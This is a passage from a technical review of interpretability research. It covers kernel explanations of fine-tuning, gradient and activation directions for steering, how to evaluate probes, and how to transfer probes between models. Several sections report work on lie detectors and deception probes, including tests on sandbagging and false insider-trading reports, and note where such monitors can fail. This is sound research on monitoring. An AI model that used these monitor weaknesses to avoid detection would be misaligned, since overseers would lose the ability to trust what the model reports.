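On five of the six sentence-pair tasks, the gap between fine-tuning and kernel regression was wider with 64 examples per label than with 16. On SNLI, it grew from 7.9 to 11.8 points. One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features more when it has more data, whereas kernel regression can't change them.

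Prompting brought kernel regression much closer to fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning adds a new classifier on top of the model. The prompted version instead adds a sentence with a blank to the input, such as "This is ___", and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Without a prompt, kernel regression fell as much as 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3 points.

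Malladi and colleagues' explanation is that a good prompt turns the task into one the model was already trained on, so fine-tuning only has to change the model slightly. They prove that if an infinitely wide pretrained network would already solve the prompted task, fine-tuning becomes kernel-like as networks get wider. The choice of output also matters. If a new classifier starts with all its weights at zero, the inner weights don't affect its output, so the inner blocks are zero and the tangent features reduce to last-layer activations. Malladi and colleagues avoided this by first training the classifier as a probe.

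They blame poor prompts for most of the failures. The prompt for question types was only a colon, and the one for MNLI and SNLI joined the two sentences with words such as "Maybe", which often made the result ungrammatical. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Kernel regression did poorly on MNLI and SNLI even though the pretrained model did much better than chance on them, and it did well on RTE even though the pretrained model was close to chance. News topics were another exception. Kernel regression nearly matched fine-tuning on them, but fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, did not behave like a kernel method, probably because the best learning rate was too large.

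### Later tests

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, accept that fine-tuning isn't always linear and propose a way to keep it so. They add a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2 ,$$

which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. Without the penalty, their upper limit on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time $t$. With it, the limit is proportional to $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $t = 100$, the penalty reduces the limit from 100 units to 10.

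When the linear approximation was good, properties of the kernel's eigenvalues correlated strongly with how well fine-tuning worked. But a strong penalty can stop the model from learning the task. The bound on the difference between the real and linearised models' predictions still grows with training time, so it guarantees little for long runs.

Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, use the kernel to decide which tokens to train on. Their method runs the whole text through the model but backpropagates through only some positions. This drops most of the token pairs from the formula for $K_W$. In models where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, their theory supports choosing the last positions, which can draw on the most text. Backpropagating through the last 100 to 500 positions usually matched or beat backpropagating through the full sequence,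 and it cut total memory use by up to 19 per cent.

This suggests that many token pairs in the kernel add little. The evidence that fine-tuning stayed in the kernel regime is weaker. Kowsher and Chen report that the average weight drift in LLaMA-3-8B stayed below 0.011 in every group of weights. But tiny changes to billions of weights can add up to a large change in the features, so this measurement is less informative than Malladi and colleagues' direct checks. The theorems about comparing positions also use hidden states as the features instead of full gradients. Kowsher and Chen describe the kernel as a guide to design, not an exact description of training.

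### Finding features with the kernel's eigenvectors

The kernel can also reveal features without labels. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every text in a data set, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the output patterns that fine-tuning would learn fastest. Lin hypothesizes that these patterns often match features the network has learned.

Lin first tested this on small networks trained to add numbers modulo 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. Researchers already know that such networks represent the inputs $a$ and $b$ as waves of different frequencies, then combine these into waves that depend on $a + b$. In a network with one hidden layer, the kernel's top 56 eigenvectors matched the waves for $a$ and $b$, and the next 56 matched the waves for the sum and difference of the inputs. The overlap with the waves for the sum was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with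 1.8 for random vectors.

The top group is weaker evidence than it looks because it matched the waves for $a$ and $b$ before any training. Lin explains that the kernel's inner-layer block contains the inner product of the raw inputs, which is zero unless two problems share a number. This structure alone produces waves. The second group is more convincing because its overlap with the sum waves was small at first and rose fastest around the time the network suddenly began to solve problems it hadn't trained on.

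Lin found similar matches in a one-layer transformer, with overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4 for the top eigenvectors in several layers. However, Lin's formulas show that the kernel for the last two weight matrices is an activation kernel times a constant that depends only on the output. Activations would have given the same eigenvectors there, so those layers don't show an advantage for gradients.

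The most relevant test used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model. Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from simple children's stories and looked for 14 grammatical features of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed 25 kernel eigenvectors and, as a baseline, the first 25 principal components of the activations. Lin used half the passages to pick the best direction for each feature and the other half to test it.

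The kernel did better than the activations on 13 of the 14 features, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.034. The largest gain was for plural words, from 0.718 to 0.799. The exception was the third person, where the activations scored 0.859 and the kernel 0.841.

Two choices in this experiment may have favoured the kernel. All 14 features describe the word the model is about to predict, and the gradients came from that same prediction. A property with little effect on the next word would be a harder test. The kernel and the baseline also used different activations, so gradients were not the only difference between them. Lin's kernel used only the MLP's output matrix in each layer, so the activations in its formula are the MLP's hidden values, while the baseline used the residual stream. Principal components of the MLP's hidden values would have been a closer match. Lin also did not steer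 the model along any of these directions, so the evidence is only correlational.

Lin also gives an example of why tangent features are hard to compute. For 1,000 texts, a model with 100 million weights and 100 possible outputs, storing all the gradients takes

$$1{,}000 \times 10^8 \times 100 = 10^{13}$$

numbers, or 40,000 gigabytes at four bytes each. Even a single output would need 400 gigabytes. One layer of activations for the same texts, with 4,096 numbers each, would need about 16 megabytes.

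Lin's remedy is the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the top eigenvectors of a matrix without storing it. The algorithm starts from a random vector $v$ and repeatedly multiplies by $K$, which quickly brings out the directions with the largest eigenvalues. If $J$ is the table of all the gradients, then $K = JJ^\top$ and

$$Kv = J(J^\top v) .$$

Standard software can compute each of the two products in small batches without building $J$. Lin used two multiplications by $K$ for each eigenvector, so finding 25 eigenvectors took 50 multiplications.

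### Activations for detection, gradients for steering

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion weights. The tasks included the gender of a pronoun, the continent a city is in, the language of a sentence, and simple puzzles such as looking up a value in a list. Each example is a context with two possible next words, such as "he" or "she" after a sentence about Carl.

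They computed three kinds of signal for each word:

- Activation values: the residual stream at the word itself, once it is part of the text.
- Activation gradients: how the loss for predicting that word changes with the residual stream at the token before it.
- Parameter gradients: how the same loss changes with the model's weights, which makes them tangent features with the loss as the output.

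They then turned each signal into a direction in two ways. The first averaged the difference between the two words' signals, which for activations gives a mean-difference direction. The second used a small encoder–decoder network that compresses a signal to a single number and uses that number to predict the difference.

The detection score is the lowest of several measures, including AUROC against neutral text and against competing classes, so a feature has to do well on all of them. The intervention score is the average change in the probability of the target word when the researchers push the model towards or away from that word. They limit the strength of each push so that a score based on how well the model predicts neutral text keeps at least 99 per cent of its original value.

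In the largest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, directions from average differences had the highest mean detection score over all 15 tasks when they were computed from activation values (0.97), followed by parameter gradients (0.93) and activation gradients (0.91). For intervention, activation values had the smallest effect, changing the target word's probability by 6 percentage points, compared with 21 for activation gradients and 22 for parameter gradients.

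The next table averages the scores, multiplied by 100, over the eight tasks on which Drechsel and Herbold also tested an ordinary logistic probe.

| Signal and method | Detection, Qwen-3.5-2B | Intervention, Qwen-3.5-2B | Detection, Mistral-7B | Intervention, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation values, average | 95.9 | 5.7 | 96.2 | 11.0 |
| Activation values, encoder–decoder | 91.1 | 5.9 | 86.9 | 7.0 |
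| Activation gradients, average | 87.0 | 16.8 | 91.8 | 21.2 |
| Activation gradients, encoder–decoder | 90.1 | 13.1 | 68.0 | 10.0 |
| Parameter gradients, average | 93.4 | 17.4 | 92.6 | 18.7 |
| Parameter gradients, encoder–decoder | 77.5 | 12.0 | 80.9 | 20.3 |
| Logistic probe on activation values | 98.9 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 10.9 |

Simple averages usually did at least as well as the trained encoder–decoder, which also took longer to fit. The logistic probe was the best detector but had almost no effect on Qwen's behaviour, which matches the split between probing and steering that Sadeghi and Becker found.

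Across all ten models, average-difference directions computed from activation gradients had about twice the effect of those computed from activation values, even though both were applied to the same residual stream. Most of the benefit of gradient-based representations therefore comes from the gradient itself and doesn't require editing the model's weights.

Gradients can also miss information that is easy to detect in the activations. In Mistral-7B, activation values identified the language of a sentence with a detection score of 91, but the averages of activation gradients and parameter gradients scored only 52 and 59. This may be because each gradient describes how to make one particular word more likely, which varies widely between words of the same language. No method steered the model well on this task.

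For comparison, Drechsel and Herbold used labels to pick the single best feature from a pretrained SAE. That feature was worse at detection than the average difference in activations, and its average intervention score was 0.050, the lowest of any method in the main comparison. Combining up to 128 features changed the results only modestly.

### One layer or all of them

For the SAEs and the average-difference methods, Drechsel and Herbold compared single layers with all layers joined. They chose the best single layer by its detection score on validation data. This table shows how much better or worse that layer did than the joined layers.

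| Method | Detection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | +0.053 | −0.020 |
| Activation values | +0.095 | −0.028 |
| Activation gradients | +0.207 | +0.072 |
| Parameter gradients | +0.143 | +0.013 |

Using the single layer gave better detection than joining layers in 84 per cent of comparisons, but better steering in only 53 per cent. An average difference can't learn to ignore uninformative layers, which probably explains why joining them makes detection worse. A trained probe might handle the joined layers better.

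The main result also depends on the choice of layer. With all layers joined, activation gradients lost most of their advantage over activation values for steering, while parameter gradients remained the strongest. The researchers chose layers by detection performance, so the activation-value directions may not have been tested at the layers where they steer best.

### Why the steering test favours gradients

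Drechsel and Herbold took activ ​​values and gradients from different tokens. "He" and "she" follow the same context, so the difference between their activations before the word is zero. Drechsel and Herbold therefore had to read activation values after the word appeared, but an intervention has to act before the model predicts it. As a result, they fitted the activation directions at one position and used them at others. Gradients don't have this problem because the candidate word enters through the loss, so they can compute the loss gradient at the token before the word.

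Selecting SAE features from the token before the word raised the average intervention score from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods. So token position explains part of the difference for SAEs, but the test didn't measure how much it explains for directions computed from activation values.

Another reason to expect gradients to do best on this test is that the intervention score measures almost the same thing as the difference in loss between the two words. The loss for a word is minus the log of its probability, so the loss for "she" minus the loss for "he" is the log-odds of "he" over "she". The difference between the two gradients is therefore the direction that raises those odds fastest in that context. The average direction's success in new contexts is still a real finding. But the score covers only the probability of a single word, and a gradient that changes the next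 word may do little for honesty or caution over a long answer.

In representation engineering and many other steering experiments, the contrasting texts already differ before the model starts its answer. Activations can therefore differ at the positions where steering is applied, so the advantage of gradients could be smaller. Drechsel and Herbold recommend activations for detecting a known concept and gradients for changing behaviour. For now, the evidence for that advice is strongest for concepts expressed by a single word.

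### Limits of gradient-based representations

The first obstacle is computation. Unlike a probe on activations, a gradient needs a backward pass, which typically takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Parameter gradients also need far more memory. Drechsel and Herbold kept only 1 per cent of the weights' gradients in the eight larger models. Random projection can help by compressing long vectors while roughly preserving their inner products. Malladi and colleagues use this property to show that LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of all its weights, has approximately the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the added matrices are large enough.

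Gradients also depend on which output or loss the researcher differentiates. A text's activations are the same whether the researcher is testing for violence or honesty, but gradients require a separate output and backward pass for each. If the model represents something that doesn't affect the chosen output, the inner blocks of the kernel give it little or no weight. This could be a serious weakness in a monitor, since a model might represent a plan that doesn't yet affect its answer, and a probe on activations could still find it.

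The appropriate kernel also depends on the optimiser. The usual kernel describes plain gradient descent, but early in training Adam behaves more as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry, so Malladi and colleagues derived a separate kernel for it. They also cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

Finally, tangent features describe the network at the weights used to compute them. If fine-tuning changes the features substantially, regression on the original ones can give the wrong prediction, as it did for question types and SNLI. Recomputing the kernel after fine-tuning describes the finished model better, but comes too late to predict the result of training. This matters for weak-to-strong training because some theories attribute the student's success to new features it learns during training.

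## How can one tell whether a good probe reflects a good representation?

Suppose a probe detects false answers with an AUROC of 0.95. That score depends on the representation, but also on how flexible the probe is, how much training data it had and how easy the test examples are. People use such scores to support four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
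|---|---|
| The information is present in the activations | Some probe, however complex, predicts the property on held-out examples |
| The information is linearly readable | A linear probe does so with a modest amount of data, and beats simple baselines |
| The model uses the information | Changing the activations along the probe's direction changes behaviour as expected, and random directions don't |
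| The probe will work on new data | The score holds up on examples from other sources, where features that accompanied the concept in training no longer do |

The claim that information is present is weak, because activations can't contain more information about a property than the text they come from. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its whole input.

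Linear readability is more informative, because it means the model has already done most of the processing needed to extract the property. But the model may not use the result. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review, describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues on models whose training examples all had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was useless for the models' task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations. Conversely, Sadeghi and Becker steered Gemma's truthfulness with a direction that barely detected it.

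### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. They worried that a probe might memorise which label goes with which word. To measure this, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. These labels have no grammatical content, so a probe can only get them right by memorising.

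Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it can also memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that word identity is easier to read there.

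Later work questioned selectivity as a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has one label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that, in one case, a prompt-based probe ranked worst of those compared on selectivity but best on the paper's other tests. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This counts the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy.

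Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Most of the probes discussed so far give one label to a whole text, and test texts are usually new, so memorising the training texts doesn't help. For these probes, it is more useful to ask what else could have produced the same score.

### What the text and the output already reveal

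Belinkov asks whether a probe accuracy of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on how it compares with baselines such as always guessing the most common label, probing simpler word vectors, or probing a copy of the network with random weights. Even a random network's representations contain a lot of information that a probe can use.

Comparing two representations also requires equal data and equal tuning. If a researcher tries ten penalties on an activation map and only one on the last token, the map may score higher because of the extra attempts. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied only the penalty of a logistic probe that judged whether answers were correct. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.84 on the response format used in training, and from 0.62 to 0.81 on another format. Many reported differences between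 representations are smaller than this variation.

A text-only baseline predicts the label from the input without using the model's activations. If this baseline does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting only topic or difficulty. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), questions came from categories on which the models were right 62, 33 and 20 per cent of the time, so the category alone helped a good deal in predicting whether an answer was right. A hidden-state probe beat the best prompt baseline by only 2.4 percentage points overall. It beat the baseline by 3.0 points within one category and trailed it by 2.5 points within another. All three differences are within the variation between test folds.

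An output-only baseline uses only the model's answer and token probabilities. The cleanest test compares a predictor trained on this output information with one trained on the same information plus the hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, it added only 0.002 and 0.004, even though the hidden-state probe alone was stronger there. For Qwen, knowing which identifier appeared was enough for an AUROC of 0.983, so a high probe score on that task is very weak evidence of a good representation.

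Output baselines also need care, because a badly measured one makes hidden states look better by comparison. One common confidence score is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that a popular software library reads this probability at a position where the model would write some other token. For Qwen3-4B, this gave an AUROC of 0.423 on one benchmark and 0.185 on another, both worse than guessing. Reading a label's probability at the position where the model would write the label raised the AUROC on the first benchmark by 0.129, averaged over three Qwen3 models.

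### Answer-likeness and correctness

The choice of output baseline is central to a paper by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026). An early version, *Correctness Is a Direction*, argued that hidden states contain much more information about correctness than the model's output does. The current version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, concludes that they mostly do not contain more.

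In the early version, they tested five models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They appended each candidate answer to its question, took the last token's activation and scaled it to length 1. From 50 labelled questions they computed two directions:

- correct answer minus no answer;
- correct answer minus the average of the wrong answers.

They used a fifth of the remaining questions to choose the layer and tested on the rest. For each question, they picked the candidate answer with the highest score along the direction. This table shows the three smallest models' accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions.

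| Model | Log-probability of the answer | Correct minus no answer | Correct minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

A direction can be very consistent across questions and still represent the wrong concept. The first direction mostly captures answer-likeness, the change that occurs when any answer follows a question. Wrong answers cause this change too, so the direction doesn't separate them from right ones. But it was far more consistent than the second direction, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 to 49 compared with 8 to 10.

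The comparison with the model's output is less convincing. The log-probability baseline uses what *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls cloze scoring, which scores each answer separately without showing the model the other options. Lettered scoring shows the model all the options and has it pick a letter, so it can compare them. Beating only the cloze baseline doesn't show that the hidden states contain more than the model could output. The direction also used 50 labelled examples, while the baseline used none.

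The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, where the direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 28.7 to 80.4 per cent. In the three smallest models, a direction computed on other TruthfulQA questions added 38 to 45 points, while one computed on ARC-Challenge added only 5 to 13. Armstrong and colleagues took this to mean that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. The direction may instead have picked up how TruthfulQA words its true answers, for instance by denying a popular belief. A text-only classifier trained on the same 50 questions would help decide between these explanations.

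The method also failed on free-form answers. Using it to choose among five model-generated answers to each trivia question lowered accuracy from 36.0 to 35.3 per cent, although perfect selection would have raised it to 46.7 per cent.

Probing hidden states sometimes works better than using the model's output. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model on hidden states, trained on a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. Because the gain varies, it has to be measured for each task against the best available output baseline.

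### Separating a judgment from its answer format

A probe that reads the activation just before a model says "Yes" may detect the next word rather than the judgment behind it. Jang and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a proposed answer was correct, then varying the instruction. In some versions they asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", and in others they had "No" mean correct.

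They first computed a mean-difference direction $w$ from labelled examples of the ordinary question, in the final layer. They then recorded activations for the same input under different instructions and subtracted them. The input is the same, so the differences reflect the instruction. A small set of directions $E$, typically eight, accounted for the variation that recurred across inputs. Removing these from the probe gives

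$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\, w .$$

In a toy example, suppose the first coordinate is +1 when the model judges an answer correct and −1 otherwise, and the second is +1 when it is about to say "Yes" and −1 when it is about to say "No". Under the ordinary question the two coordinates always agree, so the mean difference points along (1, 1). Under the negated question, a correct answer gives (1, −1) and an incorrect one gives (−1, 1), so a probe along (1, 1) scores both as 0. Comparing the same answer under the two questions shows that only the second coordinate changes. Removing that coordinate from the probe leaves (1, 0), which separates correct from incorrect answers under both questions.

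The next table gives AUROC averaged over 14 combinations of model and dataset. Jang and colleagues used none of these instructions to find $E$. The original probe scored 0.815 on the ordinary question.

| Instruction | Original probe | Isolated probe | Probe trained on that instruction | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asks whether the answer is incorrect | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
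| "No" stands for correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| "False" stands for correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| "0" stands for correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

Removing random directions, or those with the most variance, did not recover this performance. Another experiment tested whether the model uses the original direction. Adding it at an intermediate layer moved the model's answer towards "correct" in all 14 combinations for yes-or-no questions, while adding random directions or ones fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect.

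The subspace can be found without labels, but the probe still needs them. A probe trained on labelled examples of two opposite response formats did about as well, so the method saves labels but doesn't improve accuracy. Reading an earlier layer also avoids most of the problem, because the answer format starts to interfere only later. Halfway through the model, the original probe scored 0.786 on the ordinary question and 0.783 on the negated one. The second score is within 0.02 of the isolated probe's score on the negated question in the final layer, and reaching it required no subspace.

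### Probes on new kinds of data

Testing a probe under distribution shift, on examples that differ in kind from the training examples, often exposes a spurious correlation, a feature that accompanied the concept in training but isn't part of it. For example, a sycophancy probe might detect only agreement. Bajwa and Poesio guarded against this by including cases where the user was right and the model properly agreed, which made up 29 per cent of their non-sycophantic examples.

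von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a broad test of this problem in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the normal assistant would say.

In the first version of the test, true answers followed the assistant's prompt and false ones followed the character's, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The second version put both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate compliance test, the correct answer broke an instruction and a wrong answer followed it. For example, the model might be told to answer in square brackets, with the correct answer given in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, where values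 below 0.5 mean the probe tends to rank lies as more truthful than true answers.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Same, read at the end-of-turn marker | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Same, with statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
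| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |

Moving the reading position by about one token raised the AUROC on the character tests by nearly 0.3, but the probe still failed the compliance test. It scored perfectly on that test after the researchers added training questions in which the true answer disobeyed the prompt. That result is partly expected, because they designed the added questions to break the link between truth and obedience. The gain on the character tests is better evidence, because that data was not used in training. The new probe still had weak spots. On Gemma 3, for example, its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.693 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

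The follow-up question is a form of prompted probing, which worked well in Tillman and Mossing's experiments. Here it failed badly once both answers followed the character's prompt, perhaps because the character also influences how the model handles the follow-up.

The best layer for familiar data can also be a poor choice for new data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. This would happen if they detected whether the city and country belong together, since "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair but is false. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

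Asking the model to assess correctness before reading its activations also helped in some cases. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without this prompt, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. No layer or prompt made probes trained on simple facts work well on statements that required counting cities in a longer list.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tested probes on 14 unseen datasets, including statements joined by "and" or "or". In Gemma-2-9B, a probe that models negation explicitly performed more consistently across layers than logistic regression. The choice of tokens also matters under distribution shift. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models and found that several probes trained on the last token got worse when applied to every token, while one designed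 to learn from all the tokens continued to perform well.

A probe can also fail even when the information it needs is available. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. They represented Llama-3.1-8B's activations using 100 principal components of the training data. The table shows AUROC for the two harder datasets, which involve a false report about insider trading and deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging").

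| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test-dataset labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The bottom row shows that 100 components contain enough information, so the role-play probe failed because its direction was wrong. Picking the components with the most variance didn't help on these datasets. A language model found a much better set for one dataset and a slightly better one for the other by reading examples from each end of a component and judging whether the contrast would apply elsewhere.

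One probe may be unable to detect every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. The choice of instruction pair used to create honest and deceptive training examples explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance.

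### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

Selecting a layer by its test score makes a useless probe look better than chance. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers contains any information about the label, and the test set has 50 positive and 50 negative texts. The AUROC of a probe on each layer then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the layers varied independently, the highest of the 32 AUROCs would average about 0.62. With 1,000 texts in each class, it would average about 0.53. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effect, but trying several pooling rules and penalties at each layer increases it.

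The standard remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and report its score on a test set not used to choose it. If the layer does much worse on the test set than on the validation data, the validation score was inflated. Researchers should also count everything they tried. When Sadeghi and Becker compared pooling rules, they corrected their significance tests for all 18 comparisons, including those left out of their table.

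A shuffled-label control can also reveal test-label leakage. The researcher assigns the labels at random and reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, for many shuffles. The reported AUROC should average 0.5. If it averages higher, such as 0.62, the procedure is using test labels somewhere.

Shuffling labels row by row can hide a leak between the training and test sets. Suppose each question appears in five wordings, some in the training set and some in the test set. A probe can then score well by memorising each question's label. Shuffling every row separately hides this because the wordings no longer share a label. The leak shows up if all wordings of a question get the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang's control task does for all occurrences of a word. Jang and colleagues avoided the leak by keeping all versions of a question in the same fold.

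Shuffling can't detect a spurious correlation, because it breaks the label's link to the spurious feature as well as to the concept. Ordinary validation data can't detect one either. When von Klinski and colleagues used held-out training data to choose layers for two of the older lie detectors, they got layers 4 and 5 of 80, where the probes were weak or close to chance on most of the new tests. They therefore used a separate role-play dataset to choose later layers for these two, which in one case raised the AUROC on the character test with different prompts from 0.645 to 0.862.

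*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) chooses the layer where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group, rather than using test scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is layer 12. But Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12, a direction that reverses under negation still accounts for as much of the truth-related variance as the general truth direction, so good separation on the training topics doesn't guarantee transfer.

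Choosing a representation by how well its probe performs on new domains addresses this, but those domains then can't also provide an unbiased test. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) selects its layer, probe type and pooling by average AUROC across domains, and reports the best layer for several other models, so those scores are probably somewhat optimistic. A safer design trains the probe on one data source, chooses the layer and pooling on a second, and reports the score on a third.

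## Does a direction found in one model work in another?

A direction is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of a particular model's residual stream. A direction from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so it can't be multiplied with a 3,584-entry activation from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Equal widths don't solve the problem, because nothing in separate training makes two models use the same coordinates for the same content. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that probes copied between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, although the two models have the same width and depth.

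### Connecting two models with neutral text

The usual remedy is to run both models on the same ordinary text and learn to predict one model's activations from the other's. Sadeghi and Becker did this with 12,800 passages from Wikipedia, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to fit

$$M_{A\to B}\, h_A + b_{A\to B} \approx h_B ,$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations for the same text. They fitted a second map, $M_{B\to A}$, in the opposite direction. It isn't the inverse of the first, which doesn't exist when the widths differ. Neither regression uses any concept labels, so a carried direction can only work if the map happens to line up the parts of the two models that encode the concept.

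A steering direction and a probe go through these maps differently. Steering moves an activation from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$. Mapping both points into model B and subtracting gives

$$\big(M_{A\to B}(h_A+\delta) + b_{A\to B}\big) - \big(M_{A\to B}h_A + b_{A\to B}\big) = M_{A\to B}\,\delta .$$

The offset cancels, so a steering direction goes forward through the map. A probe, however, turns an activation into a score. To use A's probe on B, we have to estimate A's activation from B's:

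$$w \cdot h_A \approx w \cdot (M_{B\to A} h_B + b_{B\to A}) = (M_{B\to A}^\top w)\cdot h_B + \text{constant} .$$

The probe therefore goes through the transpose of the reverse map. The constant shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the AUROC.

For example, suppose B stores the same two numbers as A but multiplies the first by 10. Take the direction (1, 1) in A.

- As a steering direction it becomes (10, 1), because the first coordinate needs a push ten times as large in B.
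- As a probe it becomes (0.1, 1), which gives the original score, $0.1 \times 10h_1 + h_2 = h_1 + h_2$.

Applying the forward map to the probe by mistake gives (10, 1) and a score of $100h_1 + h_2$, which depends almost entirely on the first coordinate. The mistake is harmless if the map only rotates the space, because both rules then give the same vector.

The two rules come from *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), which used them to move whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs) between models. An SAE needs both rules because its encoder reads activations and its decoder writes them. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) keeps the map's offset $p$ when transferring a steering vector, so $v$ becomes $Av + p$. By the argument above, this adds a push along $p$ that is unrelated to the concept.

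### Probes survive the move better than steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between their three models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They compared each transferred probe with the target model's own probe, and each transferred mean difference with the target model's own mean difference at the same level of side effect. The table shows the share of above-chance AUROC and the share of the steering effect that remained after transfer.

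| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
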